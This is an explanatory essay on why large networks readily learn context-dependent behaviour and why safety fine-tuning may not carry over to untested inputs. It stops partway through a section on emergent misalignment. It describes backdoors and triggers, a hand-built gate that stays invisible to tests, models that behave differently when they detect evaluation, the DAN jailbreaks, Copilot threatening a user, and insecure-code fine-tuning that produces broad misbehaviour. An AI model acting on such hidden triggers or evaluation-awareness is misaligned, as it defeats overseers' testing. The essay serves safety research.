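# Why large neural networks learn context-dependent behaviour easily and lose it with difficulty

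## The argument in outline, and the terms it needs

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote down. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large neural networks, and a single network can behave quite differently from one input to the next. It may be formal in a business letter and crude in a rap lyric, or careful about medical questions in English and careless about the same questions in Welsh. Developers can test and correct a network only on a limited range of inputs before releasing it to people who will type anything. Whether the corrections carry over to untested inputs is a practical question in AI safety. In some experiments good behaviour spreads well beyond the training examples, and in others it doesn't extend to inputs unlike them. A short argument explains why it can fail to spread, but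 some terms need defining first.

### How a language model learns

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so that an answer grows token by token. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

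p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Researchers call a rule like this, which gives the probability of each response to each input, a policy. The model computes these probabilities through a long sequence of simple arithmetic, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. A large model has billions of parameters and uses the same ones for every prompt, whatever the language or subject. Training changes the parameters in many small steps, each in the direction that most improves the output on a handful of examples.

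Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. Each training step raises the probability of the token that came next, so the model learns to continue text. In an explainer from the University of New Mexico, two versions of a small model, Ministral-3-8B, receive the same message from somebody overwhelmed with work. The pretrained version continues the text, while the version with further training replies as an assistant would.

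That further training is called fine-tuning, and it uses a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, developers write or collect the answers they want, and each training step makes those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers and a grader, which may be a person, another model, or a program that checks a sum, scores them. Each step then makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. RL can therefore reward only answers the model already produces at least occasionally, while supervised fine-tuning can supply answers the model would never have written. Either method is called safety fine-tuning when the aim is to make a model honest, harmless or otherwise well behaved.

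### Contexts, triggers and backdoors

A model's training distribution is the range of inputs developers train it on and how often each kind appears. A learner driver's equivalent might be forty lessons, nearly all on dry weekday mornings in town, with three in the rain and none on a motorway at night. A context is any feature of the input that a model could react to, such as its topic, format, language or date, or the presence of tools. For the driver, contexts include rain and the presence of an examiner in the passenger seat.

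A conditional behaviour is one that a model shows in some contexts and not in others, as when a driver keeps to the limit near speed cameras and breaks it everywhere else. The trigger is the feature that switches the behaviour on. For the driver, it is the yellow box on the pole, which works even when there is no camera inside. The driver learned to respond to it from experience. A backdoor, by contrast, is a conditional behaviour that someone deliberately planted through the training data. For example, a trainer might teach a guard dog to lie down at a particular whistle before selling it, and the buyer could watch the dog for months without finding out.

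Inputs outside the training distribution can be close to it or far from it. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum essay on how safety training generalises, gives the example of a network trained to recognise forks. A fork of familiar design seen from a familiar angle is an easy test, even if that particular fork is new. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table against the light, is a hard one. On this account, training a model as a chatbot and hoping that it will also behave well when running the world means relying on it to generalise far from its training distribution.

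### Four premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. A large network has room for many behaviours.
2. It can tell contexts apart, so its behaviour can differ between them.
3. Training corrects only what it samples.
4. Behaviour elsewhere therefore depends on which solution training happens to prefer, out of all those that fit the samples.

The fourth claim is a conclusion from the other three, but the list includes it because most of the disagreement is about it.

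Researchers can measure a network's capacity directly, but the variety of text that a pretrained model can continue is nearly enough evidence for the first premise. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe how a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and how later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. In this account, the other characters need not disappear.

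Evidence for the second premise comes from models already in use. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release on the Australian newswire, reports that some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly. This is a problem because developers rely on evaluations to find out how a model behaves.

The third premise is nearly true by definition. Let D(x) be the share of training inputs that come from context x, and r(x) the average score the model earns there. Training pushes up the sum of D(x) × r(x) over all contexts. Where D(x) is zero, the term is zero however badly the model behaves, so training never directly corrects mistakes there. But because all contexts share the same parameters, a step that improves behaviour in one can also improve or worsen behaviour in another, and the premise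 doesn't cover how often that happens. At one extreme, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built a model that, after RL on any three of six contexts, refused to answer in the other three.

### Counting the patterns

Suppose a model is used in ten contexts, such as English chat, French chat, coding help and medical questions, and behaves either well or badly in each. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of behaviour. Developers train the model until it behaves well in three of the ten contexts. This rules out every pattern in which it behaves badly in any of those three, leaving 2⁷ = 128.

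All 128 patterns give the same behaviour on every training input, so they score the same and the data doesn't favour any of them. One is good in every context, while another is good in the three trained contexts and bad in the other seven. In any single untrained context, such as French chat, 64 of the patterns are good and 64 are bad. Before training, the split was 512 to 512. So training has eliminated seven-eighths of the possible patterns but, by count alone, has provided no information about French chat. Training in more contexts settles the behaviour only in those contexts. If nine were trained, two patterns would remain, and they would differ in the tenth context.

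Ten contexts is also a low estimate. Twenty yes-or-no features of an input (such as whether a tool is available, whether the message is in English, and whether it mentions a test) combine to make over a million contexts, and no developer samples all of them.

### Underspecification

The general term for this problem in machine learning is underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Held-out data are examples that developers set aside before training and use afterwards as the standard test of a model. Because these examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, two models can do equally well on them and still behave differently on data from another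 distribution.

One of their illustrations is a textbook model of an epidemic, in which each infected person infects β others a day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days. Early case numbers grow at the rate β − 1/D, and early data can determine only that difference. If it is 0.1 a day, the data fit both a disease with β = 0.2 and D = 10 and one with β = 1.1 and D = 1. The two curves agree for weeks, but at its peak the first disease has about 15% of the population infected at once, and the second about 0.4%. D'Amour and colleagues found predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude in this way.

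They tested the same question on real image-recognition networks. They trained fifty copies of one network on the same photographs with the same code, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. On the standard test, the networks averaged 75.9% correct, with a spread of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a spread of 2.4 points, about twenty times wider. The arbitrary choice of seed therefore affected performance on pixelated pictures in a way that the standard test did not reveal.

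D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe cases with higher stakes. In networks that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, the seed affected performance on a camera type absent from training more than the ordinary tests would have suggested. In language tasks, the seed affected how much a model relied on correlations between gender and occupation. Models are much larger now, but Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, still find modern language models brittle on data unlike their training data. They add that established remedies address only differences a developer can observe.

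The fifty networks had more in common than fifty random draws would, though. The seed explains the spread of 2.4 points, but not the fall from 75.9% to 19.7%, which is common to the whole group. Pixelation destroys some detail, which must account for part of the fall, but the rest suggests that training found much the same sort of solution every time, and that this solution worked poorly on pixelated images. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) reports a starker case. Two language models, small by current standards, were perfect on problems that took two reasoning steps, as in training, but failed almost entirely at other depths, with little variation in how badly they did. In that experiment, training strongly favoured a narrow solution over others that also fitted the data.

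### Why the count is not a probability

The main objection is that counting patterns shows which ones the data leave open, but not which one training finds. Inferring that the model is probably bad somewhere because most of the 128 patterns are bad somewhere assumes that training picks a pattern at random.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope dispute the claim that future AI systems are likely to become schemers, which pretend to share human aims while pursuing others, because more possible schemers than non-schemers would score well in training. They argue that the same reasoning would also imply that neural networks never generalise. Take a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of rules that fit all the examples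 is 19,999 raised to almost the hundred-millionth power. Practically all of these rules give wrong answers on new problems. Trained networks still get new problems right, even though they can also express the bad rules. Belrose and Pope cite experiments that rewarded networks for failing on held-out data and produced ones that were nearly perfect on the training set and no better than chance outside it, often with parameters close to those of a network that generalised well.

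Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, worked out what training does instead in a case small enough to analyse. Their networks learned rules that assign a 0 or a 1 to each of 128 possible inputs. Training on 64 inputs leaves 2⁶⁴ rules that fit, about 18 billion billion, and a learner that picked one of them uniformly at random would do no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. The networks did far better than this when the true rule was simple. Even before training, a network with random parameters is much more likely to express a simple rule than a complicated one. The probability of a rule is roughly proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where K measures the length of the rule's shortest description. When Mingard and colleagues weakened this bias by changing how they drew the starting parameters, the networks still fitted the training data perfectly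 but generalised worse on simple rules. Every version did badly on very complicated rules.

Engineers spent years learning to avoid overfitting, so their success may be weak evidence about problems they have yet to solve. The small networks are partial evidence against this objection because their bias was present before any training, although choosing the starting parameters was also engineering.

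The result of such a count also depends on how the possibilities are divided. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a forum post, cites Bertrand's paradox, in which the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on what "random" means. The ten contexts have the same problem. If all the surviving patterns are equally likely, the chance of good behaviour everywhere is 1 in 128. If the seven untrained contexts are merged into one called "everything else", only two patterns survive and the chance becomes 1 in 2, although the model and its training are the same. The post still gives such counts some weight as evidence, but less the further they are from how developers actually train these systems, which seems about right.

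The argument survives the objection if its fourth premise is read literally. The data leave 128 patterns open, and the preferences of training determine which one the model learns. Suppose each untrained context in which the model behaves badly makes a pattern less likely by a factor of 2ᶜ. With c = 0 every pattern is equally likely, and the chance of good behaviour in all seven contexts is 0.8%. With c = 1 it is about 6%, with c = 5 it is 81%, and with c = 10 it is above 99%. A moderate preference for patterns with fewer exceptions is therefore enough to make good behaviour in all seven likely, although only one of the 128 patterns has it. Networks do often learn a general trait where a narrower rule would also have fitted the data.

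That sum treats the seven exceptions as separate, but a network may be able to cover them all with one rule, "behave well when the input looks like training". If the network already has an internal signal for whether the input looks like training, it could learn the pattern that is bad in all seven untrained contexts almost as easily as the pattern that is good throughout. Belrose and Pope expect networks to disfavour such rules, because networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, and a model that reverses its conduct on a subtle cue has an output that changes a lot. But a cue that is subtle in the text may be prominent inside the network. Some models can distinguish an evaluation from real use, which is some evidence that the cue for training is sometimes prominent in this way.

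## How one network holds many behaviours and switches between them

A network can learn a rule such as "behave well when the input looks like training", rather than simply behaving well, only if it has room for the extra rule and a way to tie it to a signal in the input. Large networks have room for many millions of such rules, and a single component can tie a rule to a signal. It is harder to predict what training will produce. In some experiments it produces a separate mechanism for each context, and in others one mechanism for all of them.

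### Room for exceptions

Ten years ago, the usual explanation of why networks did well on new data was that their design, or the restraints engineers placed on training, kept them from simply memorising the training data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this by training networks on random labels, which could only be memorised. They randomly labelled the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. A network with 1.65 million parameters still matched the assigned labels on 100% of the training pictures. On new pictures it scored 9.78%, where guessing gives 10%. With the true labels and the same settings, the same network scored 85.75% on new pictures. Fitting the random labels took only modestly longer than fitting the true ones. On about a million photographs from ImageNet, with 1,000 categories,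 a network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

So the same design and training procedure can produce either a useful rule or a list of 50,000 exceptions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) takes the result to mean that a learning algorithm can generalise well even though the functions available to it are not simple. On this reading, the bias towards simple rules that Mingard and colleagues measured is a preference that enough data can override, so it does not firmly limit what a network can hold.

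Information theory measures how much a network must store in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A label chosen at random from ten takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so random labels for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images take about 166,000 bits. That is about a tenth of a bit per parameter, far less than the network could hold.

To measure how much a language model can store, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 11 bits per token and 704 bits in total. The strings contain no pattern, so a model can predict them only by storing them. If a trained model gives a string probability p, encoding the string with that model takes −log₂ p bits, and the model has stored the difference between that and 704. For example, a string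 with probability 1/16 takes 4 bits to encode, so the model has stored the other 700.

Morris and colleagues trained models of between 100,000 and 20 million parameters on ever larger sets of strings. The amount stored rose with the size of the set, then levelled off at around 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 strings. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16-bit to 32-bit raised the average amount stored only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, because training may miss the best possible arrangement of the parameters.

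The constant also depends on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the 3.6 bits with an earlier estimate of about 2, which Allen-Zhu and Li obtained using invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used much the same method as Morris and colleagues on another family of small models and got about 0.8 bits.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a language model with 8 billion parameters would store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. At 0.8 bits per parameter, it would store 6.4 billion bits. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the random-string experiment was 400 times smaller.

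An if-then rule takes up very little of this capacity. Suppose the model already computes a million signals about its input and can respond in a million ways. Specifying one signal takes log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20 bits, and specifying one response takes another 20. The rule "if this signal, then that response" therefore fits in 40 bits, and the model has room for 720 million such rules, or 160 million on the lower estimate.

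Forty bits is the length of the rule's shortest description, and training may store the rule less compactly. A behaviour that the model can't yet produce, such as replying in a language absent from its training data, would also take far more bits. But the margin is wide even when fine-tuning trains relatively few parameters. Developers often leave the original parameters unchanged and train only a small added set, known as a LoRA adapter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured a capacity of about 2 bits per adapter parameter on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At that rate, an adapter with a million parameters could hold 2 million bits, which is 50,000 times the length of the rule's shortest description.

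Pretraining is different because the data far exceed the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits of storage per token. When they trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until the data exceeded their capacity, and only then began to improve on new text. One explanation they offer is that a full model has to share information between examples. A large language model may therefore finish pretraining with much shared structure and still have ample capacity to learn an exception in fine-tuning.

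### Many tasks in one set of weights

A network uses the same parameters in every context, so learning one behaviour can overwrite another even when the network has room for both. A network trained on one task and then on another usually gets much worse at the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Most of the parameters are weights. Each unit, the basic component of a network, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

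Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), in *Superposition of many models into one*, prevented most of the forgetting by giving each task its own key. The key is a list of random +1s and −1s, one for each input to a layer, and the layer computes

y = W(cₖ ⊙ x)

where x is the input, W the weights, cₖ the key for task k, and ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. All tasks use the same W, but each uses it through a different pattern of flipped signs.

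A simplified case shows why the tasks barely disturb one another. Suppose a unit has N inputs, and with the right key the N products of input and weight are all +1 and add up to N. With a wrong key each product has a random sign, so most of them cancel and the total is typically about √N in size. If the same weights also store 49 other tasks, the combined disturbance is about √(49N) = 7√N. With 128 inputs that is 79 against a signal of 128, which would obscure much of the signal. With 2,048 inputs it is 317 against 2,048, or about 15%. Wider networks can therefore store more behaviours with little interference.

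Cheung and colleagues tried this on pictures of handwritten digits. They trained networks on fifty tasks in a row, for 1,000 steps each, and scrambled the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. At the end, the network with keys averaged 97.6% accuracy on the ten most recent tasks, while an ordinary network averaged 61.8%. In their widest network, with 2,048 units in each hidden layer, accuracy on the first task had hardly changed after training on the other 49.

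The method has limited capacity. In *Supermasks in Superposition*, Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) tested a version of it on up to 250 tasks. As the number of tasks rose from ten to 250, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 36.7% on a small network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, and from 97.2% to 61.1% on a network with 1,024 units in each layer.

Their own method leaves the weights at their random starting values. For each task, training finds a mask, a list of which connections to leave on and which to switch off. A random network contains so many possible subnetworks that some happen to do the task well. Adding a new mask doesn't change the weights or the earlier masks, so the network can still do the earlier tasks. The small network learned 2,500 scrambled-digit tasks with 93.45% accuracy, against 94.71% for networks trained separately on each task. On 100 tasks made from ImageNet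 photographs, with a larger network, the method reached 89.58%, against 92.55% for separate training.

On the digits, the system could also find the right mask by itself. It blended all 2,500 masks equally, fed in one picture, and calculated which mask would most increase the output's confidence if its share were raised slightly. One such calculation was usually enough, because the network gives confident answers mainly when the mask matches the task. Wortsman and colleagues warn that this method fails when a network is overconfident with the wrong task's mask. For tasks that differed only by a ten-degree rotation of the digits, they inferred the task from a batch of 128 pictures instead of one.

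The masks hold everything the system learned, so the 2,500 tasks don't measure the capacity of the weights. The small network has about 315,000 connections, and each mask has a yes-or-no entry for every connection, so the masks together take up roughly 100 megabytes. The experiment is better evidence of how much selection can do, since switching connections on and off, without altering any of them, was enough to produce 2,500 different behaviours.

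### A gate made from one unit

A message typed into a chatbot comes without a key or mask, so the network has to recognise the context from the text and select a behaviour for it using its ordinary units. Researchers call this routing. A single unit can do it, and its weights can be chosen by hand.

After adding up its weighted inputs, a unit applies some simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. Let c be 1 when the trigger is present in the input and 0 when it is absent, and let the unit compute

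g = ReLU(10c − 5).

With the trigger present, this is ReLU(5) = 5. Without it, the total is −5 and the unit outputs 0.

The gate can change a language model's behaviour by changing the scores the model gives to every possible next token. The probability of a token is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each token's score. Suppose only two tokens matter, one that begins a helpful answer, with a score of 4, and one that begins a refusal, with a score of 0. Without the gate, the probability of a refusal is 1/(1 + e⁴), or 1.8%. If the gate is connected to the refusal token with a weight of 2, it adds 2g to that token's score.

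| Trigger | Gate output g | Score for helping | Score for refusing | Probability of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.8% |
| Present | 5 | 4 | 10 | 99.8% |

Without the trigger the gate adds exactly zero. The model's probabilities are the same as before to the last decimal place, so no test of its answers on untriggered inputs could reveal the extra unit. (A closed gate also blocks training from adjusting the unit behind it, which makes the behaviour harder to remove.)

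Features inside real networks are seldom exactly 0 or 1. The −5 keeps the gate shut when c is 0.5 or less, so a faint resemblance to the trigger has no effect. The probability of refusing is 12% when c is 0.6, 50% at 0.7, and 88% at 0.8.

Gates can also respond to combinations. ReLU(10a + 10b − 15) outputs 5 when features a and b are both present and 0 otherwise, so it could act as a trigger when, for example, a certain year appears in a request for code. Giving every pair of features its own unit would take 499,500 units for 1,000 features. But *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed that each unit can help compute many pairs. A single layer can then compute all the pairs among m features, within a small error, using a number of units that grows as m^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. For 1,000 features, m^(2/3) is 100.

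### Separate pathways and shared ones

Choosing weights by hand proves only that a gate is possible. Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) found that training can produce gates too (*Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*). Their network had one hidden layer of ReLU units and received pictures of a blurred spot. It had to classify the spot by its horizontal position in one context and by its vertical position in the other, and two extra inputs indicated which context applied. The same picture could require opposite answers in the two contexts, which alternated throughout training.

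The size of the starting weights mattered a good deal. When they were small, training reshaped the hidden layer, which researchers call rich learning, and up to about 60% of the hidden units came to respond in only one context. Training pushed apart the weights linking each of these units to the two context signals, and they ended with opposite signs. In the wrong context, the unit's total input was negative, so ReLU set it to zero, just as in the hand-built gate.

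Flesch and colleagues then silenced groups of units in the trained network. Silencing the units that ignored context did not reduce accuracy, but silencing the context-specific units lowered it to about 70%, which is consistent with the network applying one compromise rule in both contexts. Silencing the units for one context impaired performance only on that context's task.

Large starting weights led to lazy learning, in which the hidden layer stays close to its random starting state and training mostly adjusts the connections from it to the output. These networks learned up to ten times faster but were less robust to noisy inputs. Their units had no comparable division of labour, and it made little difference which kind the researchers silenced.

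The same study looked for the pattern in brains. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* describes the task, in which people judged pictures of trees for planting in two gardens. Growth depended on leaf density in one garden and on branch density in the other. In brain scans, activity in frontal and parietal regions largely filtered out the irrelevant feature, as in rich learning, while activity in early visual areas didn't. Recordings from one of two monkeys on a similar task were consistent with this pattern. However, scans of this kind measure blood oxygen and provide little information about individual gates.

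A network can also do different things in different contexts without using separate units for each. *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus* compared mice with several kinds of artificial network, including transformers, the design behind today's language models. The networks had to predict the next sensory input in a sequence where the same input could occur in different hidden situations. Transformers predicted accurately without developing the clearly separated activity seen in the mice. For accurate predictions, only the aspects of the activity that the output layer reads have to differ between situations. So a language model could well have a conditional behaviour without a distinct block of units for it.

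Flesch and colleagues gave their network two conflicting tasks, so no single fixed rule could solve both. In many other cases, one rule would suit every context, and training could fit the data with either a single shared pathway or a separate copy for each context. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, worked out which of these develops in a network simple enough to solve exactly.

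Their networks have M kinds of input and M kinds of output, with the same underlying relation to learn on every route from one to the other. A translator between ten languages is a fair comparison. It could learn 100 separate pairings, or it could learn to turn each language into a common representation of meaning and that representation into each language. In the theory the units only multiply and add, and the researchers set by hand which connections are open for each route. What remains is a set of equations for how fast each pathway grows. For the middle layer, the equation is

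τ dB/dt = (P/M²) × A² × (S − A²BD)

Here B is the strength of the middle layer, A is the strength of the layers on either side, and P is the number of routes through the middle layer. S is how strongly inputs correlate with correct outputs in the data, D is the variance of the inputs, and τ sets the time scale.

With ten kinds of input and ten of output, M² is 100. A pathway that serves one route has P = 1, and its middle layer grows at a rate proportional to 1/100. A fully shared pathway has P = 100, so from the same starting strengths its middle layer grows a hundred times faster and the layers on either side grow ten times faster. This is because every training example strengthens the shared pathway, while a dedicated pathway learns from only a hundredth of the examples.

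The bracketed term is the remaining error, which shrinks to zero as the network's answers become correct. Once the fast shared pathway has solved the task, the slower ones have no error left to learn from, so the head start decides which pathway wins. Saxe and colleagues call this a neural race.

The outcome matters most on routes left out of training, because a shared pathway handles them without further training and pathways dedicated to the trained routes do not. In simulations with M = 10, the shared pathway reliably dominated once each kind of input had been trained with about 40% of the kinds of output. Below that, the network could do well on the trained routes and badly on the rest. The pattern also held for real pictures, which were rotated or scrambled in many different ways to make 1,600 tasks from one collection and 10,000 from another. Performance on untrained combinations again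 became nearly perfect at around 40%.

The 40% figure can't be assumed to hold for language models, where the relation to be learned differs from one context to another and no one sets the switches. A second finding probably transfers better. Networks with large starting weights did just as well on the trained routes but failed on the untrained ones. This is another example of underspecification, because a setting with no visible effect on the trained tasks determined whether the skill carried over.

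### Distinguishability and shared structure

Training favours shared structure where contexts need the same thing. Where contexts conflict and the network can tell them apart, it produces gates that switch between behaviours. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, a forum essay from 2026, combines similar ideas to propose how language models develop when their training keeps changing. Such changes are common because developers often alternate between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with several different graders. In the essay's proposal, the result depends mainly on two factors. The first is distinguishability, or how much computation it takes to work out which kind of training an input belongs to. The second is the pressure to share, which rises when skills transfer between the kinds of training and when training switches between them often.

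| | Contexts easy to tell apart | Contexts hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Much shared structure | Ecological generalist | Ecological generalist |
| Little shared structure | Conditional policy | Strategy churn |

An ecological generalist is a single mechanism that works in every context. For example, a model that learns addition from English and French problems doesn't need to learn it separately for each language. A conditional policy is a set of specialised mechanisms with a router that selects between them, as in the network that classified spots by two different rules. Strategy churn happens when demands conflict and the input doesn't show which one applies. If a grader rewards long answers one week and short answers to the same prompts the next, each week's training undoes the previous week's. According to the essay, real systems probably contain a mixture of all three.

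One commenter doubted that a conditional policy is distinct from a generalist, because a router with specialists behind it is itself a single structure that works everywhere, which is how the essay defines a generalist. The author largely agreed, saying that all three kinds can count as general strategies. Churn depends on the time step, a conditional policy depends on features of the environment, and one kind can contain another.

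The commenter is right about behaviour, because two networks that give the same output for every input are the same policy, whatever happens inside them. But the internal difference can have consequences. In the experiment by Flesch and colleagues, silencing some units impaired performance in one context but not the other, which wouldn't happen if the mechanism were fully shared. The distinction appears to be a matter of degree that researchers can measure. For a model with a planted trigger, the author suggests another test, in which researchers ask the model in ordinary conversation whether it has a trigger and examine its internal activity while it answers. If the information is accessible in that activity, a single strategy of waiting for the trigger describes the model better than two separate policies. The test assumes that researchers can read such information reliably.

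The commenter also questioned how a router could arise at all. Suppose training uses only context A and then only context B. Within each stage the same behaviour is always right, so the network never gains anything by recognising which context it is in. A router helps only if the contexts overlap in time or keep alternating, and the author replied that the essay's argument was meant for the alternating case.

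Experiments with digits and spots support the commenter's point. Cheung and colleagues scrambled the pixels differently for each task, so in principle the task could be identified from the input. The ordinary network, trained on the tasks one after another, still forgot the earlier ones, and the network with keys succeeded because the researchers had supplied the routing. Flesch and colleagues alternated contexts during training, and their networks developed gates without help.

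The speed of alternation also seems to matter. The comments describe an experiment with transformers that had to infer a numerical relation from a few examples in the prompt. Earlier work had found that such a model memorises the relations it meets in training when there are few, and learns a general method when there are many. In the new experiment, the researchers changed the relations during training. The slower the change, the more likely the model was to churn, meaning that it kept replacing old memorised relations with new ones. Otherwise it learned the general method, which also works on future relations.

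Even when its tasks stay fixed, a network can pass through more than one strategy during training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) followed transformers as they learned to continue sequences from a set of random processes. They learned in distinct stages, and early in training their output was closest to that of a simple general method for nearly every number of processes in the set. The length of training can therefore affect which kind of solution a network has. The essay's scheme is still informal, and its author and the commenters agree that it needs mathematics and an experiment designed to test it.

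### Personas

The gates described so far respond to one or two features and change one behaviour. A language model may have a much broader switch, because it learned from text by millions of people. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone can write stiffly to an employer and casually to a friend and still have one persona, as long as the persona and the situation together predict what they write.

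Recognising the speaker makes text easier to predict, so pretraining encourages this ability. In a small demonstration reported in Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, the writer gave the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B 143 words of a new article by a colleague, Timothy B. Lee. The model was released before the article existed, but it named Lee as the author. Its attempt to continue the article in his style was poor.

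On this view, the probability of an answer y to a prompt x is a weighted average over personas z:

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

The first factor measures how strongly the prompt points to each persona, and the second describes what that persona would write. *R$^2$A* (2026) calls these persona selection and persona realisation, and adds that the formula describes the model's behaviour without requiring the network to have a separate module for each.

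A small example shows how this differs from a gate. Suppose a careful adviser persona gives dangerous advice 1% of the time and a reckless one gives it 60% of the time. After a neutral prompt, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the careful adviser, so the chance of dangerous advice is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 7%. Suppose also that clues such as capital letters, swearing and talk of easy money are each three times as common in text around the reckless adviser, and that each is independent of the others. One clue shifts the odds to 3 to 1 and raises the chance of dangerous advice to 16%. Two clues raise it to 31%, and three to 45%.

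Several weak clues can together bring out a persona, even in combinations that never appeared in training, whereas a gate on one feature would stay shut until that feature appeared. A persona also brings its other traits with it. The gate in the table above changed the score of one token, but a shift towards the reckless adviser would change the model's tone, the facts it mentions and its advice on money as well as medicine.

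Some early chatbots took on a different character in response to a single prompt. In February 2024, Understanding AI recounts, a user told Microsoft's Copilot that they disliked its new name, SupremacyAGI, and the legal duty to worship it, both of which were made up, and asked whether they could still call it Copilot. Copilot adopted the character, insisted on the name, called itself the user's master and threatened punishment. Microsoft blocked the prompt within days. Another prompt, from December 2022, asked ChatGPT to play DAN, short for "do anything now", a character free of the usual rules, and the model then gave answers it would normally have refused. Users produced at least 13 versions of DAN over the following year as OpenAI patched them one by one. Developers have since trained models on large collections of such prompts, which mostly stops casual users from getting around the rules,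 though experts still can.

An explicit instruction to become DAN is close to an ordinary trigger, and the two kinds of switch can combine. If a network computes how strongly the text suggests a particular persona, that number is a feature like any other, and a gate can respond to it.

Some evidence suggests that personas correspond to something inside the models and aren't only a way of describing their output. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) recorded the internal activity of several models as they played many different characters. In each model, the main direction in which the characters differed lay close to the line from the average of the other characters to the default Assistant. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that models with chatbot training can recognise when they are producing a text themselves, while purely pretrained models can't. So the Assistant probably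 has a special status among the personas a model can adopt. Neither finding proves that a persona governs every behaviour in the way the formula suggests.

Giving the Assistant a special place does not remove the other personas either. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) scores how strongly a model expresses a given persona, averaged over its answers, and notes that this score can be low under the default prompt but high when a prompt describes the persona and asks for it. In the example of the two advisers, fine-tuning that moved the neutral odds from 9 to 1 to 999 to 1 would cut dangerous advice on neutral prompts from 7% to about 1%. But if the reckless adviser itself stayed the same, a prompt that favoured it strongly enough would still raise the figure to nearly 60%.

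## When training data teach a condition and when they teach a general trait

If fine-tuning can shift the balance between personas, a few thousand bad examples on one subject could change how a model behaves on every subject. Several groups have found this, and their results are the strongest evidence against the view that networks learn conditional behaviour easily. Other experiments with similar examples produced bad behaviour that appeared only when a trigger was present. Much of the difference comes from the other data in the training set.

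### A general trait from narrow examples

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example can make it behave badly in many other situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported the first case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

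A conditional rule would have fitted the data just as well. Every training example was a coding request, so the model could have learned to write insecure code without changing its other behaviour. It had enough capacity to learn such a rule, and coding requests are easy to distinguish from casual conversation.

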